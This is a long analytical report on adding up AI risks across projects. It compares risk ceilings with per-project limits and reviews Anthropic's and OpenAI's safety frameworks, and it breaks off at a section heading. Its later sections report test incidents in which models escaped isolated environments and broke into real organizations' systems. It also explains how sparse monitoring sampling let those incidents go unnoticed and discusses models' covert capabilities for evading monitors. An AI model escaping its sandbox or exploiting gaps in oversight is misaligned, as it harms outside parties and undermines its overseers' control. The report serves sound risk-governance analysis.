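# Organization-wide risk ceilings and per-project risk budgets for AI deployment

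## How small risks add up, and three ways to limit them

Organizations usually approve AI systems one at a time. A company with 200 AI deployments may have reviewed each one separately and found each risk small enough to accept. But no review covered the combined risk of all 200, and perhaps nobody has calculated it. An organization can cap the combined risk of everything it runs, or keep judging each project against a separate limit. Nuclear, aviation and banking regulators have dealt with versions of this choice for decades, and AI developers now face it too.

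Large organizations already run AI on this scale. NASA alone listed 425 uses of AI in the US government's inventory for 2025, according to FedScoop. The full inventory lists 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Most of these uses were still in pilots or earlier stages. Fortune (2024) reported more than 400 uses at the bank JPMorgan Chase, which has since doubled the number in production within a year, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan's Dimon Positions AI as Competitive Banking Battleground*.

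### Three designs

Here, a *project* is any unit that gets its own approval, such as a model release, a product, an internal use or one customer's deployment. An *organization-wide ceiling* limits the combined risk of all an organization's projects. A *per-project limit* applies to a single project, and whoever checks it ignores the others. An *allocated budget* is a per-project limit set by dividing the organization-wide ceiling among projects, so that the budgets sum to the ceiling. The nonprofit SaferAI also uses the word "budget" in its proposals for AI.

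A per-project limit and an allocated budget look almost the same to a project team, which in either case gets a number it has to stay below. They differ when a company with 200 projects launches another. Under a per-project limit, the new project gets the same number as the others, and the company's total risk rises. Under an allocated budget, somebody has to find a share for the new project, from a reserve or from the other 200 projects, or persuade whoever owns the ceiling to raise it.

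Each of these limits depends on a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk that the decision-maker has said it will accept. Ideally, the tolerance specifies a probability and a severity. For example, a company can use "no more than a 1% chance per year of an incident costing over $10 million" as a ceiling and divide it by 200, which it cannot do with "low risk." The tolerance normally applies to the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards. A developer may use a *safety case* to argue that this risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a specific setting.

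### What 200 small risks come to

The figures here are an illustration and describe no real company. Give each project a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a year, or one in a thousand. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that a failure in one project says nothing about the chances in any other. A project gets through the year with probability 0.999. All 200 get through with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, so the chance of at least one failure is

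1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. Each review can have been right about its own project, and the company still has nearly one chance in five of a serious failure every year.

Suppose the board instead starts with a limit for the whole portfolio, accepting a 1% chance per year that at least one project fails seriously. Dividing that equally among the 200 projects gives each one 0.005%, or one in 20,000, which is twenty times stricter than the 0.1% limit that every project passed. The company could also divide it unequally. It might give a medical chatbot a hundred times the share of a tool that sorts invoices, as long as the shares add up to 1%.

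Dividing by 200 may look as if it relied on independence. It doesn't. For two projects A and B,

P(A or B fails) = P(A fails) + P(B fails) − P(both fail).

Adding the two chances double-counts the years in which both projects fail, and the last term subtracts the extra count. That term cannot be negative, so the plain sum is never lower than the true chance of at least one failure. The same is true for 200 projects, however their failures are related. For the company in the example, the sum is 20%. The true chance is between 0.1%, if the projects always fail together, and 20%, if no two ever fail in the same year.

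This makes addition useful to an organization that knows little about how its projects' failures are related. It can sum the separate chances and be sure that the chance of at least one failure is no higher than the total. When failures overlap heavily, though, the sum greatly overstates that chance, so the limits are stricter than they need to be. The guarantee also depends on accurate estimates. If each project's chance of failure is really 0.05% instead of 0.005%, the total could be 10% instead of 1%. A company would have to watch one such project for thousands of years to tell from its failures which figure was right, so the shares have to be based on modelling and judgement.

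### One common cause

At the opposite extreme, all 200 projects run on the same model, and the only thing that can go wrong is a fault in that model, with a 0.1% chance per year. This is a *common cause*, a single fault or event that makes several projects fail together. Reviewing each project separately would still give a risk of 0.1%. But the chance that the company sees any failure drops from 18% to 0.1%, and if one happens, all 200 projects fail at once.

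The expected number of failures is the same in both cases. If failures are independent, it is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 per year. If they share a common cause, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of 200 failures, which also gives 0.2 per year.

A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose each project has a 0.09% chance of failing from its own fault, and there is a 0.01% chance of a shared event that makes every project fail. Reviewers would still put each project's risk at about 0.1%.

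| How failures are linked | Chance of any failure | Chance of ten or more | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | about 2 in 100 trillion | 0.2 |
| Mostly separate, small shared cause | 16.5% | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| One common cause | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2 |

In the middle row, a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each project's risk. This barely changes the chance of at least one failure, but it raises the chance of ten or more from practically zero to one in 10,000. The company could not tell from the 200 separate reviews which row it is in.

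Expected harm, then, always adds. If each failure costs $1 million, the expected annual loss is $200,000 in every row, and a company can find it by summing its projects without knowing how they are linked. The chance of a very large loss depends almost entirely on those links. Banks rely on this when they count diversification as a reason to hold less capital. However, two hospital systems that serve as each other's fallback may do more damage if they fail in the same week than if they fail a year apart. Expected harm still adds, but only if each project's figure includes the extra damage it does when others are down too, which a review of one project in isolation is likely to leave out.

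For the same individual chances of failure, linked failures are better than independent ones if a single failure would be a catastrophe, because bunching makes a catastrophe less likely in any given year. Linked failures are worse if the organization can absorb one failure or five but not 200. Under a ceiling on the chance of any failure, the common-cause company looks 180 times safer than the independent one, but under a ceiling on the chance of losing more than $50 million, the independent company looks safer.

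### How closely AI failures are linked

Evidence indicates that failures of AI systems are far from independent, a problem insurers call accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI agents, reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. A flaw in one of these models could quickly reach every application built on it, and so can a deliberate change. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many users found the model sycophantic. Any product that took the update changed its behaviour after its own review was over.

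Trout and colleagues also give reasons to be somewhat less worried. Providers maintain several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup ready with a second provider. A backup protects well against an outage, but less well against a mistake that both models make.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that buying the best model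 from each of three vendors gives less variety than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, though some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

In a 1986 study of software reliability, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They kept 48 programs that had passed an entry test and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues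 traced many of these joint failures to places where the specification was hard or ambiguous. The common cause was therefore partly in the instructions, and using different models would not have removed that part. A company whose 200 projects all follow one internal policy document could have the same problem.

Combining different programs still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues let programs vote in groups of three, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied code from twelve models on 224 problems. They found that voting groups of five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

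All four experiments count wrong answers on tests. Serious failures of a working product are rarer and involve people and safeguards as well as a model, so a company can't use these figures to determine which row of the table it is in. The experiments do show that a company that assumes independence will somewhat overstate its chance of having any failure, and may understate by many orders of magnitude its chance of having a great many at once.

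Even the cautious method of adding up every project's risk can miss some risks. Trout and colleagues describe failures that emerge when many agents interact, for instance when one agent's behaviour changes another's and the effect feeds back. Such a failure may not belong to any single project, and if it is missing from all 200 reviews, it will also be missing from their sum.

### More uses and more years

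The 0.1% in the example is a chance per year, and it conceals an assumption about how heavily people use each project. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the mismatch between safety tests, which typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, and deployed models, which process billions a day. They give each query a probability *pᵢ* of producing the unwanted behaviour. Over *n* queries, the chance of seeing that behaviour at least once is

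1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The formula for the 200 projects also applies to queries. For example, a behaviour that appears once in a million queries has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries and a 63% chance of appearing in a million queries in use.

Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. The risk of the riskiest queries rises in a regular way as a test grows, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to a larger one. Their forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. That is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but rather coarse for checking a share of 0.005%, where a tenfold difference determines whether the ceiling is kept or broken.

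An approval can become outdated even if the project itself stays the same. If traffic grows tenfold after the review, the expected number of failures also grows about tenfold, and nobody will notice if the project exceeds its limit unless someone checks again. Risk also accumulates over time, so a limit means very little unless it states the period it covers. The 200 independent projects have an 18% chance of at least one failure in one year and about 86% over ten. A ceiling of 1% per year permits a chance of nearly 10% over a decade, even if it is never exceeded.

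### Why capability thresholds do not add up

The limits described so far are all limits on risk, but AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds*. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish these from risk thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold sets how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, such as being able to give real help with making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. Risk depends on a model's abilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it and how well prepared society is, so a capability threshold is only a proxy for risk.

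Risk thresholds can be added together when they share a unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. Koessler and colleagues give the example of rocket launches in the United States, which used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the old sum of 90. The old limits worked like per-project limits, while the new one works like a ceiling, so a launch can now run a little more risk from debris if it runs less from toxic gas.

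Capability thresholds can't be added up in this way. Adding a model's skill in biology to its skill in hacking gives no meaningful number, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may unintentionally set the two thresholds at different levels of risk. Capability also belongs to the model, so 200 deployments of one model share a single capability level, although each creates a separate exposure to risk. And a model below the threshold simply passes, which gives the company no figure for the risk that remains. The company therefore can't calculate a total for 200 deployments that pass, even though their risks still add up.

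Companies use capability thresholds because capabilities are much easier to test than risks are to estimate. Koessler and colleagues advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide anything alone. In 2026 Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds were still the usual criterion among frontier developers, and that rules for combining several risks into one judgement were often absent or implicit. The main practical objection to a numerical ceiling for AI is that it needs a quantity that can be added, and the only such quantity is risk, which developers estimate poorly. A second objection is that harms differ in kind. Deaths, stolen money and violated rights have no obvious common unit, so a company may need a separate ceiling for each kind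 of harm.

Some developers do estimate risk, but they estimate *marginal risk*, which is the risk a system adds given what others already do, or given some other baseline. *Absolute risk* is the risk the system poses in itself. Koessler and colleagues consider marginal risk usually preferable where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided the baseline is clearly defined. But the baseline often moves. If every release may add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of the one before, ten releases can each pass the test and together raise the risk by a full point. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and it lets small risks add up over time as they did across the 200 deployments.

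### Five questions to ask of any risk limit

The same five questions apply to a limit on AI, on a reactor or on a trading desk.

1. What is the unit that gets a limit? It may be a model, a product, a site or the whole organization, and whatever falls between the units escapes.
2. Who sets the number? A regulator, a board and a project team have different reasons to want it high or low.
3. How is the total computed, if anyone computes it? The answer includes which harms count, over what period, and what the calculation assumes about common causes.
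4. What happens on a breach? The project may have to stop or add safeguards, or somebody may have the power to raise the limit.
5. Who may change the measure? The 200 projects in the example have a yearly chance of failure of 20% by simple addition, 18% if their failures are independent and 0.1% if they share a single cause. Whoever may switch from one assumption to another can bring the company under its ceiling without making any project safer.

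## Anthropic: a risk report for the whole company, without a numerical ceiling

Until early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged catastrophic risk one model at a time. It now publishes a regular report on the risk of everything it runs. Neither the report nor the policy behind it states how much total risk is acceptable.

### From single models to the whole company

The policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for the most severe harms from AI, such as existential threats. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, applied its requirements model by model. Anthropic tested each new frontier model against a list of capability thresholds, and when a model reached one, the company had to upgrade its safeguards to a matching standard. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could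 not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, on February 24, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new version introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic said would "quantify risk across all our deployed models."

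Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

The rewrite widened the assessment but loosened the limit. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the previous policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3 keeps a set of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of its rivals. The stricter conditions for keeping catastrophic risk reliably low are now recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. Under version 2.2, a single model could, on paper, stop the company. Version 3 adds a requirement to assess the total risk across models, but no total automatically triggers a stop.

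### What a Risk Report covers and who approves it

A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models and actions as of a chosen date, at most 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, as well as any internal model whose risks of misalignment or of automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. This includes any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously.

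The reports appear every three to six months, not with each release. Between them, Anthropic publishes an analysis of a single model in two circumstances: when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic analysed whether Claude Mythos Preview might act autonomously in ways that contribute to serious harm later. Heavier use of an existing model doesn't trigger an analysis, so if Anthropic signed up ten times as many customers for one, it would not have to assess the added exposure until the next regular report.

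For each threat, Anthropic has to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It then has to give an overall risk assessment and a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy has only one sentence of instruction on the overall assessment, with no method for combining the threats.

Anthropic's own specialists write the report, and colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board. Both people who make the final decision therefore work for the company under assessment, though there are some checks on them. At least 200 employees receive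 the unredacted report, and Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the trust asks for one or if the company has significantly redacted a report on a model past the threshold for automated AI research.

A risk-benefit determination lets a company accept more risk when it expects larger benefits, whereas a 1% ceiling rules out a total risk of 2% however valuable the products are. Weighing risks against benefits is reasonable when nobody can estimate the total risk to within a factor of ten, but the company that estimates the benefits is also the one that wants to go ahead.

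### Four threats, rated in words

The policy names four threats:

- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings
- AI that automates research and development
- AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
- AI that helps well-funded teams develop new ones

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covers the company's activities as a whole but assesses each threat separately, starting with sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic rated that risk "very low" and did not state a maximum acceptable risk for any threat or for all threats combined.

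Ratings like these are hard to add up. Suppose, for illustration, that "low" means a chance below 1% a year. Four threats rated "low" could then have a combined chance of nearly 4%, and nobody has said whether 4% is also low. Readers also can't tell whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or fifty times the risk.

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. The 186-page report describes the company as of July 15. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In the main incident, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people and organizations on the internet while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),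 a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution.

The same commentary notes that offensive hacking is not one of the four threats. It has no chapter or rating, although it prompted more changes in the report than anything else. Anthropic counts a break-in by one of its models as evidence about misalignment but does not assess the harm to the victim separately, so a whole-company report can include every model and still omit a kind of harm.

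The wider scope brought in an internal model that a rule about product launches would have missed. Axios reported that Anthropic calls it Model 2 and has no plans to release it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test that asks models to diagnose past problems from Anthropic's own work, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic treats 85% as roughly the level at which a model could replace its research staff. The company reviewed Model 2 before using it internally, but only briefly and mostly through discussion among key staff. It tried the model first in places with better controls.

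### A total with no numbers in it

Anthropic did define a total for misalignment risk, which thezvi summarizes as the expected unmitigated catastrophic harm from all misaligned computations. Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.

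This is a sum of expected harms, so its parts add up however they are linked. The whole can be written as

total = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent + engineered + other pathways.

*Known* misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to believe exists. *Pervasive* misalignment shows up across a broad range of inputs, so tests ought to reveal it, while *context-dependent* misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. *Engineered* misalignment is the kind that a person or an AI system puts there on purpose. The last term covers anything outside eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic lists, which range from sabotage of safety research to a model copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic splits each of the first three terms again:

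term = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August then argues for eight claims, and most of them put a word where a number would go.

| Part of the total | Anthropic's claim about the risk | Anthropic's claim about mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | expected harm is low | likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | very unlikely to exist | somewhat likely |
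| Unknown, context-dependent | expected harm is low | likely |
| Engineered | risk is low | no separate claim |
| Other pathways | threat modelling is sufficient | no separate claim |

The structure is right for a ceiling. Although thezvi accepts the formulas as true by definition, he doubts that anyone knows what numbers to put in them. Even with rough numbers, if each of the three factors could be off by a factor of three, their product could be off by a factor of 27.

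Rating risks in words also obscured a problem that would have been visible with numbers. No term in the sum can be negative, so the total can't be smaller than its largest part. thezvi points out that Anthropic rated engineered misalignment alone as "low," so the total must be at least "low." Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" for the total. It may have used "low" a little more loosely for the one part than for the total, but nobody can check without a definition. thezvi is inclined to rate the total "medium."

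Another weakness is that most of Anthropic's claims depend on its first, which does not appear in the table. In it, Anthropic says its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to get around the methods it uses to watch them. It bases this mostly on tests in which models did badly at reasoning out of sight or disguising their actions. Most of the other claims rely on the absence of alarming evidence as a sign of safety, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of them would fail if the first were false. The eight claims therefore share a common cause of failure, though they look like separate barriers, and if the first is false, several parts of the total would be too low at once.

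### Three intrusions in 141,006 test runs

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of an outside organization, a different one each time. The models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards for the tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they could reach the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured.

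A later letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress gives the number of runs that Anthropic reviewed as 141,006. That makes the rate

3 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.000021

or about one intrusion in 47,000 runs. Somebody who checked 1,000 of these runs at random would have had only about a 2% chance of finding one. Across all of them, the same rate yields three break-ins at real organizations. No single run looked dangerous enough to stop, and the harm came from the number of runs.

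The rate of three intrusions in 141,006 runs is uncertain. In thezvi's account, all of the runs had unintended access to the internet, whereas the letter describes them only as the runs under review. If a tenth of them had access, the rate per exposed run would be one in 4,700. The letter also includes questions about which models and what period the runs cover, and whether Anthropic can now affirm that there were no other incidents. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth intrusion by September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. If it came from the same runs, the rate would be one in 35,000. Even if the count of three is correct, so few events are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. That range assumes the runs were independent, but they shared at least one cause.

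The UK institute's tests show how much the rate depends on the conditions of a run. In late July, its staff ran one challenge 122 times with several models, which they deliberately gave internet access. Ten of the runs, about 8%, led to autonomous actions against real targets. That is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's rate, although the institute counted actions and Anthropic counted successful intrusions. Even so, a company that estimated next year's risk by multiplying one in 47,000 by its number of runs could be wrong by orders of magnitude if the new runs had easier access to the internet.

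Anthropic did not notice any of the intrusions until it went looking. Automated monitors check all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 0.2% of others. According to the security commentary, the cyber incidents happened where the figure was 0.2%, which is one likely reason they went unnoticed. At that rate, even a monitor that never makes a mistake has only a 0.6% chance of seeing at least one of three events, and it would take about 350 events to give it an even chance. This matters for Anthropic's claim that it would probably mitigate harm from misalignment, which rests partly on the argument that a model would have to try many times and the company would catch at least one attempt. That is plausible where monitors read every exchange, but where they read one in 500, a model could make a great many attempts before one was caught.

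### 133 million chats without a filter

The second case involved far more traffic and, as far as Anthropic can tell, caused no harm. Anthropic hires outside firms whose workers chat with its models and give feedback for training. In May 2025 it began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but these did not run on any of the firms' traffic until April 2026. The security commentary reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people, whom only the firms had vetted, and about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* ranks this as the most serious disclosure in the August report, above Model 2 and the change in the misalignment rating.

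A single setting had turned off both the filters and the log of chats they would have flagged, for every contractor at once. Anthropic can't have discovered the gap through an alert from this log, because it had received no entries for eleven months.

Anthropic later ran the transcripts it still had through another model, which flagged 62 that did not come from authorized safety testing. The company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them, which is reassuring, but only about the transcripts it had kept. It also argued that real help with a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained work, not a handful of exchanges. But 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each, which weakens that argument. Many contractors had enough time for sustained work, even if almost all of them used it to do their jobs.

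Small chances add up here too. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one contractor in 100,000 had both the wish and the ability to misuse an unfiltered model. Someone vetting a single contractor could easily dismiss that risk, but among 50,000 contractors, the chance of at least one such person would be about 39%.

The case also shows that a whole-company rating can be wrong even if nobody miscalculates. Anthropic had assumed in its February rating that the filters were on, but they were off. In August it changed that rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low." A review of product releases could easily have missed the contractors' chats, because the contractors were not customers and their chats were not part of a release. A ceiling on the whole company's risk would in principle have covered the chats, but someone would first have had to know that they lacked filters.

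### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed parts of both reports. It began with the February report's section on automated research and development, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models was very low. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. This finding is about the argument, and the risk could still have been very low. But if the rating serves as a limit, nobody can tell from an unsupported rating whether the company is within that limit.

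METR split its review of the August report by section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went deeper, because Anthropic shared a large amount of non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

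Anthropic has changed that threshold. It now considers the threshold crossed if AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In April the company clarified that it meant twice the rate of progress, not twice the researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 specified that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This change took effect on July 8, one week before the date the August report describes.

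Anthropic gave a respectable reason for changing the measure. It wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration, and if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may continue. It also publishes every change in a log. But the company changed the measure shortly before applying it, and an outside reviewer with access to its data then found the result doubtful. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve each report, can also propose a new definition of what it measures. The board approves such changes after consulting the trust. thezvi expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has technically crossed, and wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event.

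Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. On November 30, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 explicitly leaves Anthropic free to pause when it sees fit. A company can evidently pause without a numerical ceiling, but outsiders then have no published figure from which to work out when it will pause or what would let it resume.

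### The argument over marginal risk

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise because of what it calls a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to influence what happens. The pause could therefore increase total risk. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

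The policy therefore lets Anthropic argue from marginal risk, the risk its systems add to that already posed by other developers' systems. OpenAI's framework also has a clause on rivals. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report; otherwise, they are only informed.

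There is a good case for considering marginal risk, which is how much a company changes the total risk. Suppose other developers create a 9% risk of a catastrophe and Anthropic adds one percentage point. If Anthropic stops, the world still faces the 9% risk and may lose safety research that would have reduced it. A company that considered only its own absolute risk might make the wrong choice.

This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. If ten developers each add one percentage point of risk, each can show that stopping alone would leave nine-tenths of the danger in place. All ten continue, and the total risk is 10%, which none of them would have approved as a whole. The 200 separately approved projects pose the same problem, but here it arises across companies. In the "boiling frog" dynamic that Ziosi and colleagues describe, risk builds up over time as each release becomes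 the baseline for the next, whereas here it builds up across companies in the same year.

Adding up marginal risks can also leave out a risk completely. If any one of ten equally capable models would be enough to help an attacker, removing one would only lead the attacker to use another. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, and so is the sum, although the models together create the entire danger. If the estimates are right, the sum of absolute risks is never lower than the total risk, but the sum of marginal risks can be, so a company cannot use marginal risks as shares of a ceiling.

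Board approval addresses only part of this. It involves people who do not run the company day to day, and it requires the argument to be made openly. But the extra vote depends on an earlier judgement that the industry's absolute risk is high and that the marginal argument mattered a great deal, and the people who normally approve the report strongly influence both findings. The board and the trust also govern only Anthropic, so they can refuse its one point but not the other nine.

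Anthropic has partial answers. If it is about to have a model past the threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does. These promises restore something close to an absolute limit when competition leaves Anthropic able to keep it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that third parties, who could assess all ten margins together, decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are good enough.

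## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: approval one model at a time

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, still manage severe risks much as Anthropic did before 2026. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards if they find any. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for that model. In August 2026 OpenAI had to use this procedure on a model called Astra, which it thought might be its first to reach the highest danger level in its policy.

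### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's policy is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2, from April 2025, still appears to be the latest. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but in September it was still linking to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2.

The framework covers only *severe harm*, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks an ability only if it can measure that ability and sees a plausible path from it to severe harm. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in version 2 because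 it did not meet these criteria. The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy matters for any total of risk, because it tends to exclude harm from many small failures, which builds up gradually and could have been repaired along the way.

Each kind of ability has two thresholds. *High* means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and *Critical* means that it creates a new kind of danger. A model with High cyber ability can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. One with Critical ability can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Models at either threshold need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

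A decision goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because attackers may find a way around refusals.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a deeper study first, such as tests by outside experts.
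3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways this deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the residual risk.

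The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the leadership decides whether to adopt them.

OpenAI's framework does not define "sufficiently minimize" with a number. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 clearly better than the previous version but objected that the sections on safeguards generally leave out how much assurance OpenAI needs. Two reviewers could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions on the same report if one required the chance of severe harm to be at most one in a million and the other accepted one in a hundred.

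### The clause on rivals

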